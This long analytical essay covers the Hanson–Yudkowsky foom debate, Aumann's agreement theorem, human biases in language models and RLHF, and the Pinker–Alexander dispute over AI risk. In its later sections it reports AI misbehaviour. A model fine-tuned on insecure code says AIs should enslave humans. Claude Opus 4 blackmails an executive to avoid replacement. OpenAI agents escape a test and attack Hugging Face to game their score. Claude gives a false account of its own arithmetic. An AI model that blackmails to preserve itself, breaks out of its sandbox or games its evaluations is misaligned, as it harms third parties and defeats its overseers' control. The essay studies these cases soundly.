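They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. At those limits, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of 11, or about three and a half bits of evidence.

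### Hanson's case: growth rates and shared innovations

Hanson started from the history of growth. Growth has been fairly steady for long periods, but a few times a much faster kind has appeared with little warning. He counted perhaps four of these jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From their timing and size, he estimated that another could come within a century, take a few years at most, and leave an economy that doubles every week to month, compared with about every sixteen years when he wrote. So Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected enormous change.

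Hanson then asked who would gain from the next jump. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He thought this was mainly because information leaked. People could copy their neighbours' methods, and shared standards made copying easier. He expected the same of machine intelligence.

To test the opposite view, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving its own tools, keeps them secret, and plans to emerge strong enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.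 By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's case is a good warning against expecting too much from a clever idea. But it is one example, and his tools did not alter the minds of his team.

### Yudkowsky's case: a mind that improves itself

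Yudkowsky based his answer on how the AI itself would work. In his account, both evolution and human thought search a vast range of possible designs for the few that work. So far, these search processes have hardly changed. Cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and science has not yet redesigned the human brain. An AI that understood its own program could rewrite the part that does the searching, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next.

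He expected this process either to fizzle out or to run away. Suppose each improvement enables further improvements worth r times as much. If r is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10. If r is 1.1, the total reaches about 57 after twenty rounds and keeps growing. A small difference in r therefore decides the outcome, and nobody could measure r in 2008.

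Speed matters as well. Suppose human engineers take 24 months to double the speed of computers. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take 12 months, then 6, then 3. All the doublings would take less than 48 months in total, and the process would stop only at some physical limit. Yudkowsky developed a similar model during the debate.

One objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. This is some evidence against the objection, but it comes from the only lineage that reached that level, and a machine's designers might meet obstacles that evolution did not.

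Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the searching process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. But the three increases seem to be of similar size. Hanson also read Yudkowsky as crediting farming to writing, although few early farmers could write and what they wrote did little for their crops. Yudkowsky replied to such criticism that his theory supported only loose predictions, such as that progress should speed up if engineers thought a million times faster. This is a fair limit, but it also makes the theory hard to refute.

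The two cases interact, because the value of copying depends on how fast the leading project improves. Suppose rivals copy everything the leader does, but six months late. If the leader's abilities double every two years, it is never more than about 19% ahead. If they double every month, it is 64 times ahead, and if they double every week, 67 million times. Hanson expected an economy that doubles every week to every month, so his argument requires copying to become much faster too.

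### Past cases or a model of the case

People who study judgment call Hanson's method the outside view, which predicts an event from what happened in similar cases. The inside view works out how the particular case will unfold. For example, one can predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock by pointing to other people who drank it and died, or by tracing how the poison blocks the signals from his nerves to his muscles, which doesn't require having seen anyone drink it.

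Yudkowsky's rule for choosing between them is sensible. If every part of a problem is precisely predictable, a detailed model works even for something new, as when engineers plotted the path of the first rocket to the Moon. If there are many cases with the same causes, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own, the past record is safer. The trained forecasters who began from base rates were relying on this. If the causes change, he thought the past record is unreliable too, and people can only examine the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

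In 2008, Yudkowsky would not have bet against Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a computer chip, continuing to 2015. But it depends on engineers who think at human speed, so he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once machines did the engineering.

Hanson denied that one had to choose between crude comparison and a model of causes. He argued that people understand even a hammer through many abstractions that each ignore some details, considering its weight when they carry it and its colour when they hang it on a wall. He preferred the abstractions of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases. Yudkowsky answered that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class nearly assumes the conclusion.

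The choice of class can decide the forecast. A simple rule starts by treating every possible rate of success as equally likely. After k successes in n cases, it gives the next case a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here a success means that one small group or lineage took over:

| Class of past cases | Takeovers | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| First life and human intelligence | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Those two, farming and industry | 2 of 4 | 50% |
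| Farming and industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Teams with better tools, such as Engelbart's (say 1,000) | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |

Neither man used this rule, and it is far too crude for a real forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on the list. Superintelligence resembles each of these classes in some way. A forecaster can't say which resemblance matters without a view about what causes takeovers, so even the outside view relies on a model.

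The inside view has the opposite weakness, because a model can be persuasive and wrong. Econlib (2013), in a post about the book, dismissed the idea of superintelligence, partly on the grounds that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. The post's writer agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would arrive in a gradual and decentralized way, but was surprised that Hanson found one plausible at all. Hanson was modest about his own method, and put the probability that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

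### The theorem against agreeing to disagree

Both men knew a mathematical result that seemed to forbid their disagreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they meet these conditions:

- they have the same prior probabilities;
- they revise them by Bayes' theorem, each using his or her own information;
- their resulting probabilities are common knowledge.

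Two people have common knowledge of something when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. They need not share their evidence.

The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given only what is common knowledge. In each of them, the first person's probability is q₁, whatever her private information, so the average over all of them is also q₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is q₂. Both averages are the probability of the same event, given the same common knowledge and the same prior, so q₁ equals q₂.

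A card game shows why common knowledge is necessary. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and two players, Ann and Bob, estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann says 1/2 because she knows it is low, and Bob says 1/3 because he knows only that it is not the 4.

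Their answers differ even though each could have worked out the other's beforehand. Bob thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ann could not have told whether he would say 1/3 or 1. When Bob announces 1/3, Ann learns nothing new, because she already knew the card was not the 4. If she then repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out the 3, because with that card she would now say 0. He moves to 1/2 and they agree.

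Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias. One person tosses it once and sees heads, so the rule in the last section gives a 2/3 chance of heads next time. Another tosses it once, sees tails and gets 1/3. When they compare estimates, both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, they may need to exchange estimates several times before they agree, because an estimate of 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses.

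Aumann saw that real people who respect each other still disagree. He thought they might have different priors or suspect each other of systematic errors, and he cited Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper for the second possibility. Anyone in a dispute can therefore use the psychology that inspired Overcoming Bias as a reason not to give way.

### Whether honest people can keep disagreeing

Hanson had already argued that this reason is usually a bad one. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) describes two witnesses who see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. Mary has no good reason to trust her impression more just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, she may give her impression more weight, but then John should give hers more weight too.

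They report that the theorem still holds when its conditions are relaxed. John and Mary can be slightly unsure of each other's honesty and still end up with similar estimates. They can even be full of biases, provided that each has a rational core that treats the rest of the mind the way the head of a company treats reports from unreliable staff. If both are seeking the truth, Mary should also be unable to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below her latest one. In real arguments, people can usually predict this easily.

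Different priors are the main way rational people could still disagree. Hanson (2006) tried to narrow this exception in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*. He argued that a person who trusts his own prior over someone else's needs some reason to think that whatever produced his was better at tracking the truth, and that having been born with it is not such a reason.

Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that people break standards they hold others to, not that they lie. People criticise a judge who rules on a case in which he has an interest, but they trust their own judgment over other people's without much evidence. In a survey Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

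The argument is strong against people who claim superior judgment without evidence, but weaker as a description of all disagreement, because it relies on general impressions of how people argue, some of which Cowen and Hanson admit may be wrong. A LessWrong reader also objected that people may disagree honestly because their priors and ways of processing evidence may differ by chance, with no known way to settle which are better. Hanson replied that one can always move towards the other person's opinion, and that refusing is irrational if it makes one less accurate on average. He did not say in that reply how far to move.

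Cowen and Hanson had also noticed that academics who accepted the theory still disagreed, even with one another. In their acknowledgements, they thanked Yudkowsky for his comments, so he and Hanson had both thought about this problem at least four years before their debate.

### How each explained the other's error

Hanson had warned against the easiest explanation for a disagreement, that the other side is biased. In January 2007, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2007), he wrote that each side in a controversy invents theories of bias to explain why the other side disagrees, and that people are not critical enough of these theories. In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), he said that he tried to disagree about facts reluctantly, if at all. Hanson's *In bias, meta is max* (June 2008) pointed to a finding that people who know more about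 bias become more likely to blame a disagreement on other people's biases, a form of the bias blind spot.

In the debate, Hanson mostly criticised Yudkowsky's method. He said Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had worked out for himself, which no wider group of analysts had adopted or tested on varied cases. Hanson argued that it was therefore up to Yudkowsky to show why anyone should accept them.

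Yudkowsky's diagnosis, offered on 8 December, was that Hanson treated future minds as sealed boxes that behave like people but cost less, and never asked what would happen if someone opened a box and made the mind inside larger, faster or better designed. He also doubted that untested abstractions were Hanson's real objection, because Hanson's own model of growth with machine workers applied new mathematics to a situation nobody had observed. That is a good point about consistency, but it does not make Yudkowsky's abstractions any better tested.

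Yudkowsky suspected that feelings were involved too. Hanson had described the plan to build a friendly AI as a kind of total war, and Yudkowsky thought this might be fuelling the dispute. He added that others could equally suspect him of being unwilling to accept the future Hanson foresaw.

Two days later he explained how people who both know the theorem can still disagree. Suppose Ann has evidence that makes an event four times as likely as not, so she says 80%. Bob thinks she overrates her evidence and counts it as only two to one. His own evidence is six to one against the event, so he combines the two and says 25%. If Ann still trusts her own estimate of her evidence, she combines four to one with one to six and gets 40%. They agree on how strong Bob's evidence is, but they still differ because Bob trusts Ann's judgment of her evidence less than she does.

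At that point, Yudkowsky wrote, the argument tends to turn into psychoanalysis. He listed three excuses a person might give for not yielding: the opponent makes plainly flawed arguments, has not understood the person's own, or trusts himself too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's knowledge of bias did not lead them to agree. On 8 December, Yudkowsky doubted that they would finish the conversation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an encyclopaedia entry by Dai and Crowley with the same title as the book, records that they debated the subject in person in June 2011 and that Hanson returned to it in 2014. If each had trusted the other as much as himself, they might have settled on about 3%, which is midway between 1% and 10% on a log-odds scale.

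Their training may have helped in smaller ways. They stated their probabilities, listed what they agreed on, and looked for the assumptions that divided them. Yudkowsky described exhausting himself on a walk trying to work out why he believed AI depended on a few large insights. But each still found a reason to give the other's opinion less weight than his own. A discussion on Overcoming Bias suggests one cause that has little to do with vanity: people can see their own reasons in detail but cannot easily see anyone else's. Two people are also far too few to show what knowledge of bias usually does, especially when both had publicly committed to their positions.

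### What has happened since 2008

No AI project has outgrown the rest of the world. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built systems of similar ability and repeatedly overtaken one another. Ideas have spread much as Hanson expected. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and competitors soon built on it. Progress has also required vast computing power and many engineers, which fits his picture better than one of a small team with a few deep insights.

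Other events count against Hanson. He expected brain emulation to come first, but AI researchers have got much further without it. He had also praised Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Language models learned far more by training on text, and a single general method has produced skill in many subjects at once.

Yudkowsky did not foresee this path either. He has since acknowledged that AI based on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He takes this as a sign that events can move faster than even he expects. A critic could answer that the systems became capable without first redesigning themselves, the part of the process he had stressed.

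The absence of a sudden takeover is very weak evidence about who was right. Hanson gave a 99% chance that none would happen and Yudkowsky gave 90%, so even if everyone knew today that none ever would, this would favour Hanson by only 1.1 to 1. A takeover would favour Yudkowsky by at least ten to one. Yudkowsky also expected little to happen until a machine could substantially improve itself, so both men would predict years of close competition before that point.

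AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop their successors, which makes the question easier to test than it was in 2008. If Yudkowsky is right, the company whose systems do most of this work should eventually pull ahead of its rivals, and each round of improvement should come sooner than the last, even without more people or computers. If Hanson is right, rivals should keep catching up even as progress accelerates. But companies can hide their best systems, and faster progress could also come from their spending, so outsiders may find it hard to tell these possibilities apart until one company is already far ahead.

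## Language models as a test of the warning against anthropomorphism

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that the most capable machines would learn from ordinary human writing. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. They then train it to be a helpful assistant, partly on people's ratings of its answers.

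Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a machine would share a human trait only if something in the way it was built produced that trait. A program that learns to continue human text has to reproduce boasting, anger and muddled reasoning, because the text is full of them. His argument therefore implies that language models should show human traits, and researchers can test for them.

### Human mistakes in a machine's answers

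In 2025, Simon Malberg and three colleagues published 30,000 test questions covering thirty cognitive biases. They gave the questions to twenty language models and found each bias in at least some models.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on the same questions, known as CogBias. They left out the questions on stereotypes and turned each of the others into a choice between the least and most biased answers. Over ten attempts at each of 2,900 questions, Mistral-7B chose the less biased answer 42.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B chose it 45.8% of the time.

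These scores are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, and an answer that matched neither option counted against the model. An average over 29 biases can also hide the fact that a model shows some of them strongly and others not at all.

In a 2025 study, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several language models and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting, which psychologists call omission bias. In the moral dilemmas, this bias was stronger in the models than in the people.

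In another experiment from 2025, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues looked for something closer to a motive. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the position it had argued, and further if the instructions let it choose which essay to write. People do the same, and psychologists usually explain it by a need to feel consistent. GPT-4o may do it without any such need, since human writing contains many people who defend what they have just said, and a program that continues such writing will do so too.

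### How training can exaggerate a bias

Horter and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when the people who rate a model's answers are biased. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and fit a scoring program to the choices. The usual assumption is that

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

where β measures how reliably people choose the better answer. If A is one point better, people choose it 73% of the time when β is 1, but only about 52% of the time when β is 0.1. The developers then train the model to give answers that score well.

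Using a fixed β means treating every wrong choice as a random error. This ignores bias, which does not cancel out as more ratings are collected. In the experiment, simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training on their ratings, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time.

The formula suggests why a 75% majority became almost unanimous. With β at 1, if raters choose an answer 75% of the time, the formula scores it about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3) above the alternative. Training rewards higher scores, so the model learns to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time instead of three-quarters of the time. It therefore makes the mistake that raters prefer more consistently than the raters do.

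To correct this, the researchers asked another language model how likely each preferred answer was to reflect a bias, and gave suspicious ratings a lower β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the estimated chance of bias, θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a rating with a 20% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. With this change, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time and Qwen3-8B 60.0%, both higher than before any of this training.

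The remedy works only where the judge can recognise the bias. For 21 kinds of bias, the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and results on each improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For four kinds, it was right less than 55% of the time, and results improved by one point at most.

The judge was also a version of Mistral-7B, tuned to follow instructions, and it picked out the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. The model could apparently recognise errors it would make itself, as people who have taken a course on bias often can. But the untuned version may just have been worse at answering questions in general. The researchers had also reversed the judge's verdicts on biases where a small sample showed it was regularly wrong.

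The experiment used simulated raters and models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. It showed that training can pass on and magnify a human bias. Finding out how biased the best current systems are would require testing those systems.

The biases also have a different cause in language models. People take mental shortcuts partly to save time. Horter and colleagues point out that language models are not under the same pressure. A model that has learned to anchor makes the same error as people but doesn't save time by doing so.

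### Behaviour that no person would show

Cheung, Maier and Lieder also found that most of the models, unlike their human subjects, tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Such a model advises against reporting a friend if asked whether to do so, but may also advise against keeping quiet if asked about that instead. A psychologist who knew only about people would have had no reason to look for this bias. A comparison of models with and without chatbot training suggested that this training was the likely source of the models' biases.

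Other differences are inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, as taught in school. It had learned from human text how to explain addition, but had developed its own method of doing it. That method is unfamiliar, but people also give false accounts of how they reached a decision.

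The writer Robert Wright argues in an interview with Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that language models are a lot like the human mind because they perform the same core functions, even though nobody understood those functions well enough to build them in deliberately. The addition example partly supports this, since the function is the same, but someone who predicted Claude's errors from the way children carry digits would expect them in the wrong places.

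The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that people misjudge language models by measuring them against human performance. One mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something unrelated, such as an unclear instruction, caused it to fail. Another is to deny that an ability is real because the model uses a method people don't. Someone making this second mistake would dismiss Claude's addition even though it gets the sum right.

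Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, documented a case of the first mistake. In earlier work, language models did worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received training on the task. When Lampinen gave large models a few examples first, they did better than the people.

Both mistakes lead people to underrate machines, so Millière and Rathkopf's warning complements Yudkowsky's, which was mostly against imagining machines as too human. A tester can't use either warning to tell which way a particular judgment is wrong. The same fluency that may lead people to overrate a model when it answers a question about grief also makes its failures at simple puzzles look stupid.

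### The assistant as a character

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed the persona selection model. To predict text well, a language model has to learn what many kinds of people, including fictional ones, would write. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. On this view, people who talk to an assistant are talking to a character whose traits come from human writing, and it makes sense to predict the character's behaviour partly as one would predict a person's.

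The best evidence for this is an experiment in which treating the model like a person would have given the right prediction. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes without telling them. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics. Yet the model afterwards gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the users had asked for insecure examples for a class.

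A programmer who thinks of the model as a code-writing machine would expect it to write worse code but otherwise stay the same. The result makes more sense as an inference about character. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who gives it to a teacher on request is not.

But the experiment also shows that training can replace a model's humanlike character far more easily than experience changes a person's. A decent programmer whose employer made him write 6,000 bad programs would not start recommending the enslavement of humanity. Marks and his colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and whether something else in the network could have aims of its own.

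Whether an assistant acts from a human model of behaviour or from calculation affects what we should predict it will do. In another experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, models working as email assistants in a fictional company read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of trials.

Staying in operation serves almost any goal, so an agent might blackmail the executive for instrumental reasons. It might also do so because the emails read like the opening of a thriller. In one version of the test, the replacement would have the same goal, which should remove most of the instrumental reason, as it did for the machine that calculated pi. Several models still resorted to blackmail. This result fits the thriller explanation better, though a model might also have discounted the company's assurance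 that the replacement would share its goal.

In a further version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. So it was not simply playing along with what it took to be fiction. The researchers had built the situations to leave few other options, which makes the percentages a poor guide to ordinary use.

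### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents left the confines of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that the agents seemed mainly concerned with how the test scored them.

People who fear superintelligence see this incident as the kind of thing they have long predicted. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* discusses it alongside their argument that a machine can do great harm without malice. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes it as an attempt to cheat on a test by hacking companies, and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited it as one of his reasons for wanting to slow AI development.

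Sceptics see a failure of ordinary security. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argues this about a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. Korman calls the real danger mundane and says the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse.

The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about what will follow as the systems improve. If the sceptics are right, better locks, permissions and monitoring should make such incidents rarer even as agents become more capable. If the worried side is right, each generation of agents should find ways around the precautions that contained the previous one. A few years of incident reports could help decide between these predictions, if companies publish the attempts they stop as well as those they fail to stop.

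The incident is ambiguous as a test of the warning against anthropomorphism. The agents may have been imitating people, since students cheat too and language models are trained on text about many who did. But a much simpler explanation is that training rewards agents for their scores, which teaches them to pay attention to how they are scored. One can predict this without supposing that the agents felt ambition or fear, and Yudkowsky recommended in 2001 that people think about machines this way.

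### Pinker and Alexander

That autumn, two writers who call themselves rationalists argued over whether fear of superintelligence depends on a confused idea of intelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who ran LessWrong's 2011 survey and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on 20 September.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates before an audience reward clever put-downs and bring out the psychology of dominance, and suggested that bets should be about checkable predictions. Alexander replied that he agreed such debates are bad for finding the truth, but had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable. Although both men knew how an argument should go, a good part of their exchange was about who had insulted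 whom.

#### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

One of Pinker's arguments resembles Yudkowsky's. Pinker holds that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which people have because of their evolutionary history. A machine that engineers build as a tool has no such history. In an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

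Commenters in the Alignment Forum thread *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* objected that Pinker had missed the argument from instrumental goals, which holds that a machine may seek power as a means to something else. They were right that refuting the idea of a machine that lusts for domination does not answer this argument. Pinker addresses a version of it when he dismisses as preposterous the machine that consumes human bodies to make paperclips. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese account of The Decoder's report on his letter, he objects that the example assumes a machine that would pursue a single goal to a crazy extreme.

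Today's assistants partly support him. They weigh many considerations at once, and someone who asks one for paperclips gets advice about suppliers. But language models also weaken his reason for expecting machines to lack a drive to dominate. A system without ancestors who fought for rank can still learn that drive from what people have written about their own struggles for it. The model trained on insecure code had no evolutionary history, yet it produced text about enslaving humanity. It is unclear whether such talk would ever guide sustained action, but the lack of an evolutionary history no longer settles whether a machine would seek to dominate.

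Yudkowsky and Soares are as firm as Pinker in rejecting the idea that an AI would have a drive to dominate. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they compare this idea to old magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off beautiful women. The artists imagined being the alien but forgot to leave out their own tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine can be capable without human motives. Deep Blue's lack of passion for chess did not hurt its play, though a young human player who lost all interest in winning would soon stop improving.

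They expect disaster to come from strange actions that nobody asked for and that training produces in complicated ways. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, but so would many other surprises, and nobody can tell from it how bad they will be.

#### Intelligence as a quantity

Pinker's other main argument is that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. In the letter Alexander quotes, Pinker writes that an intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

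Alexander answers that he needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each model is more intelligent than the last, a later one will eventually exceed people. He reminds Pinker of a dispute in 2022. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 did. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", which Alexander counts as another failed prediction. That is a little unfair, because a person can expect improvement and still doubt that it will be exponential. But according to IT之家, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

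Alexander also offers evidence that intelligence behaves like a quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called g, or general intelligence. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. In language models, work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto suggests that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

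This is good evidence that models improve at many things together, but weaker evidence that they will pass people at everything. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models have more data and computing power than older ones, which raises all their scores. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on one test and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on another, while people score 70 on both. A single factor explains all the variation in the models' scores, yet the newest model is ahead of people on one test and far behind on the other. If progress on the second test stops at 60, models will never reach the human score of 70.

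Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think that it will stop just short of human ability. He is right to ask for a reason, since chess programs went straight past the world champion. However, a system that learns only by imitating people may be limited by their ability. The clearest progress beyond human ability has come in subjects such as games and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

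Alexander illustrates his point about words with a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. It claims to prove that no machine can be bigger than a person, since a snake is longer but thinner and a bubble has a large surface with little in it. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. A vague word like "bigger" causes no trouble when one thing exceeds another in every relevant way. But Alexander accepts that present AI systems, unlike the cruise ship, are still better than people at some things and worse at others.

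He cites the Epoch Capabilities Index as a measure of progress. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index from many tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, about 10 points a year, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay separate from the exchange, argues that forecasts of this kind make sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown. If three models score 40, 60 and 80, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1,600, 3,600 and 6,400, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress seem to accelerate. Epoch partly meets this objection by fitting its scale so that a step changes the odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, but those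 are still odds on the tests Epoch chose.

The objection hardly weakens Alexander's basic argument, which depends only on the order of the models. It matters more for predicting when a machine will overtake people, or how far ahead it will then be.

Hanania, introducing an earlier email discussion with Pinker, suggests that disputes over g may have led people to imagine intelligence as a single scale running through every species and on to machines. That may explain why some people find Alexander's picture natural. This explanation carries no weight under Yudkowsky's rule for accusations of bias until someone has shown that the picture is wrong.

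#### Dates and odds

Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence releases biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker observes that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away.

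The remark is easy to misread. The passage he quotes puts the killing in 2030, and the most likely year for an event can still be an unlikely one. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next two years, 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen then, and the cumulative chance does not pass one half until 2030. Pinker does mention that the authors' medians were later. His ridicule has more force against the story itself, because it has many specific steps. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him making the same complaint about people who add "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning.

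Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Nobody can calculate them from past extinctions, and forecasters' records on other questions have not helped show whose figure to trust. But people who refuse to give a number are still judging how likely the scenario is. Someone who calls it preposterous presumably thinks it much less likely than one in five, and a reader can't tell whether that means one in fifty or one in a million. In a large survey that Noahpinion describes, the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance, depending on the wording, and the average answer was between 15% and 20%.

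Pinker and Alexander are closer on practical questions than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow down. Robbins's account points to a disagreement that future events could help settle. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people themselves to hand over control of such things.

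### Which predictions have held up

The evidence counts against the broad form of Yudkowsky's 2001 warning, that a machine without a human past would be unlikely to have human traits. His reasoning holds up better than his examples. He told people to ask what would put a trait in the machine, and in language models the traits come from the text and ratings used to train them. In 2001 he mentioned copying from human literature as something a fairly stupid AI might do, but capable AIs now learn that way.

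The old picture of AI as a golem that ruins its task because it cannot understand what its master meant also fits language models poorly. They usually understand the purpose of a loosely worded request. When they misbehave, misunderstanding is seldom the best explanation, as Yudkowsky and Soares now stress. Pinker has also acknowledged that his doubts about how far language models would improve were wrong.

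Two predictions have held up well. Machines can match people using different methods, in both arithmetic and chess, and a system trained for a score may pursue it in ways its makers did not want. The second prediction holds even for systems that are plainly not superintelligent, so it does not assume an intelligence explosion.

No one has yet tested whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. Today's assistants mostly behave as though they care, and if the persona selection model is right, this is partly because they imitate characters who care. A much stronger system might not behave this way. Human writing contains no example of a mind far beyond the human for it to imitate, and developers increasingly train models by rewarding results, which may reinforce methods that no human character would use. Researchers can already watch for a loss of human traits by giving successive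 models the same tests of human bias and of character. If those traits fade as training on results increases, experience with today's assistants will be a poor guide to later systems.
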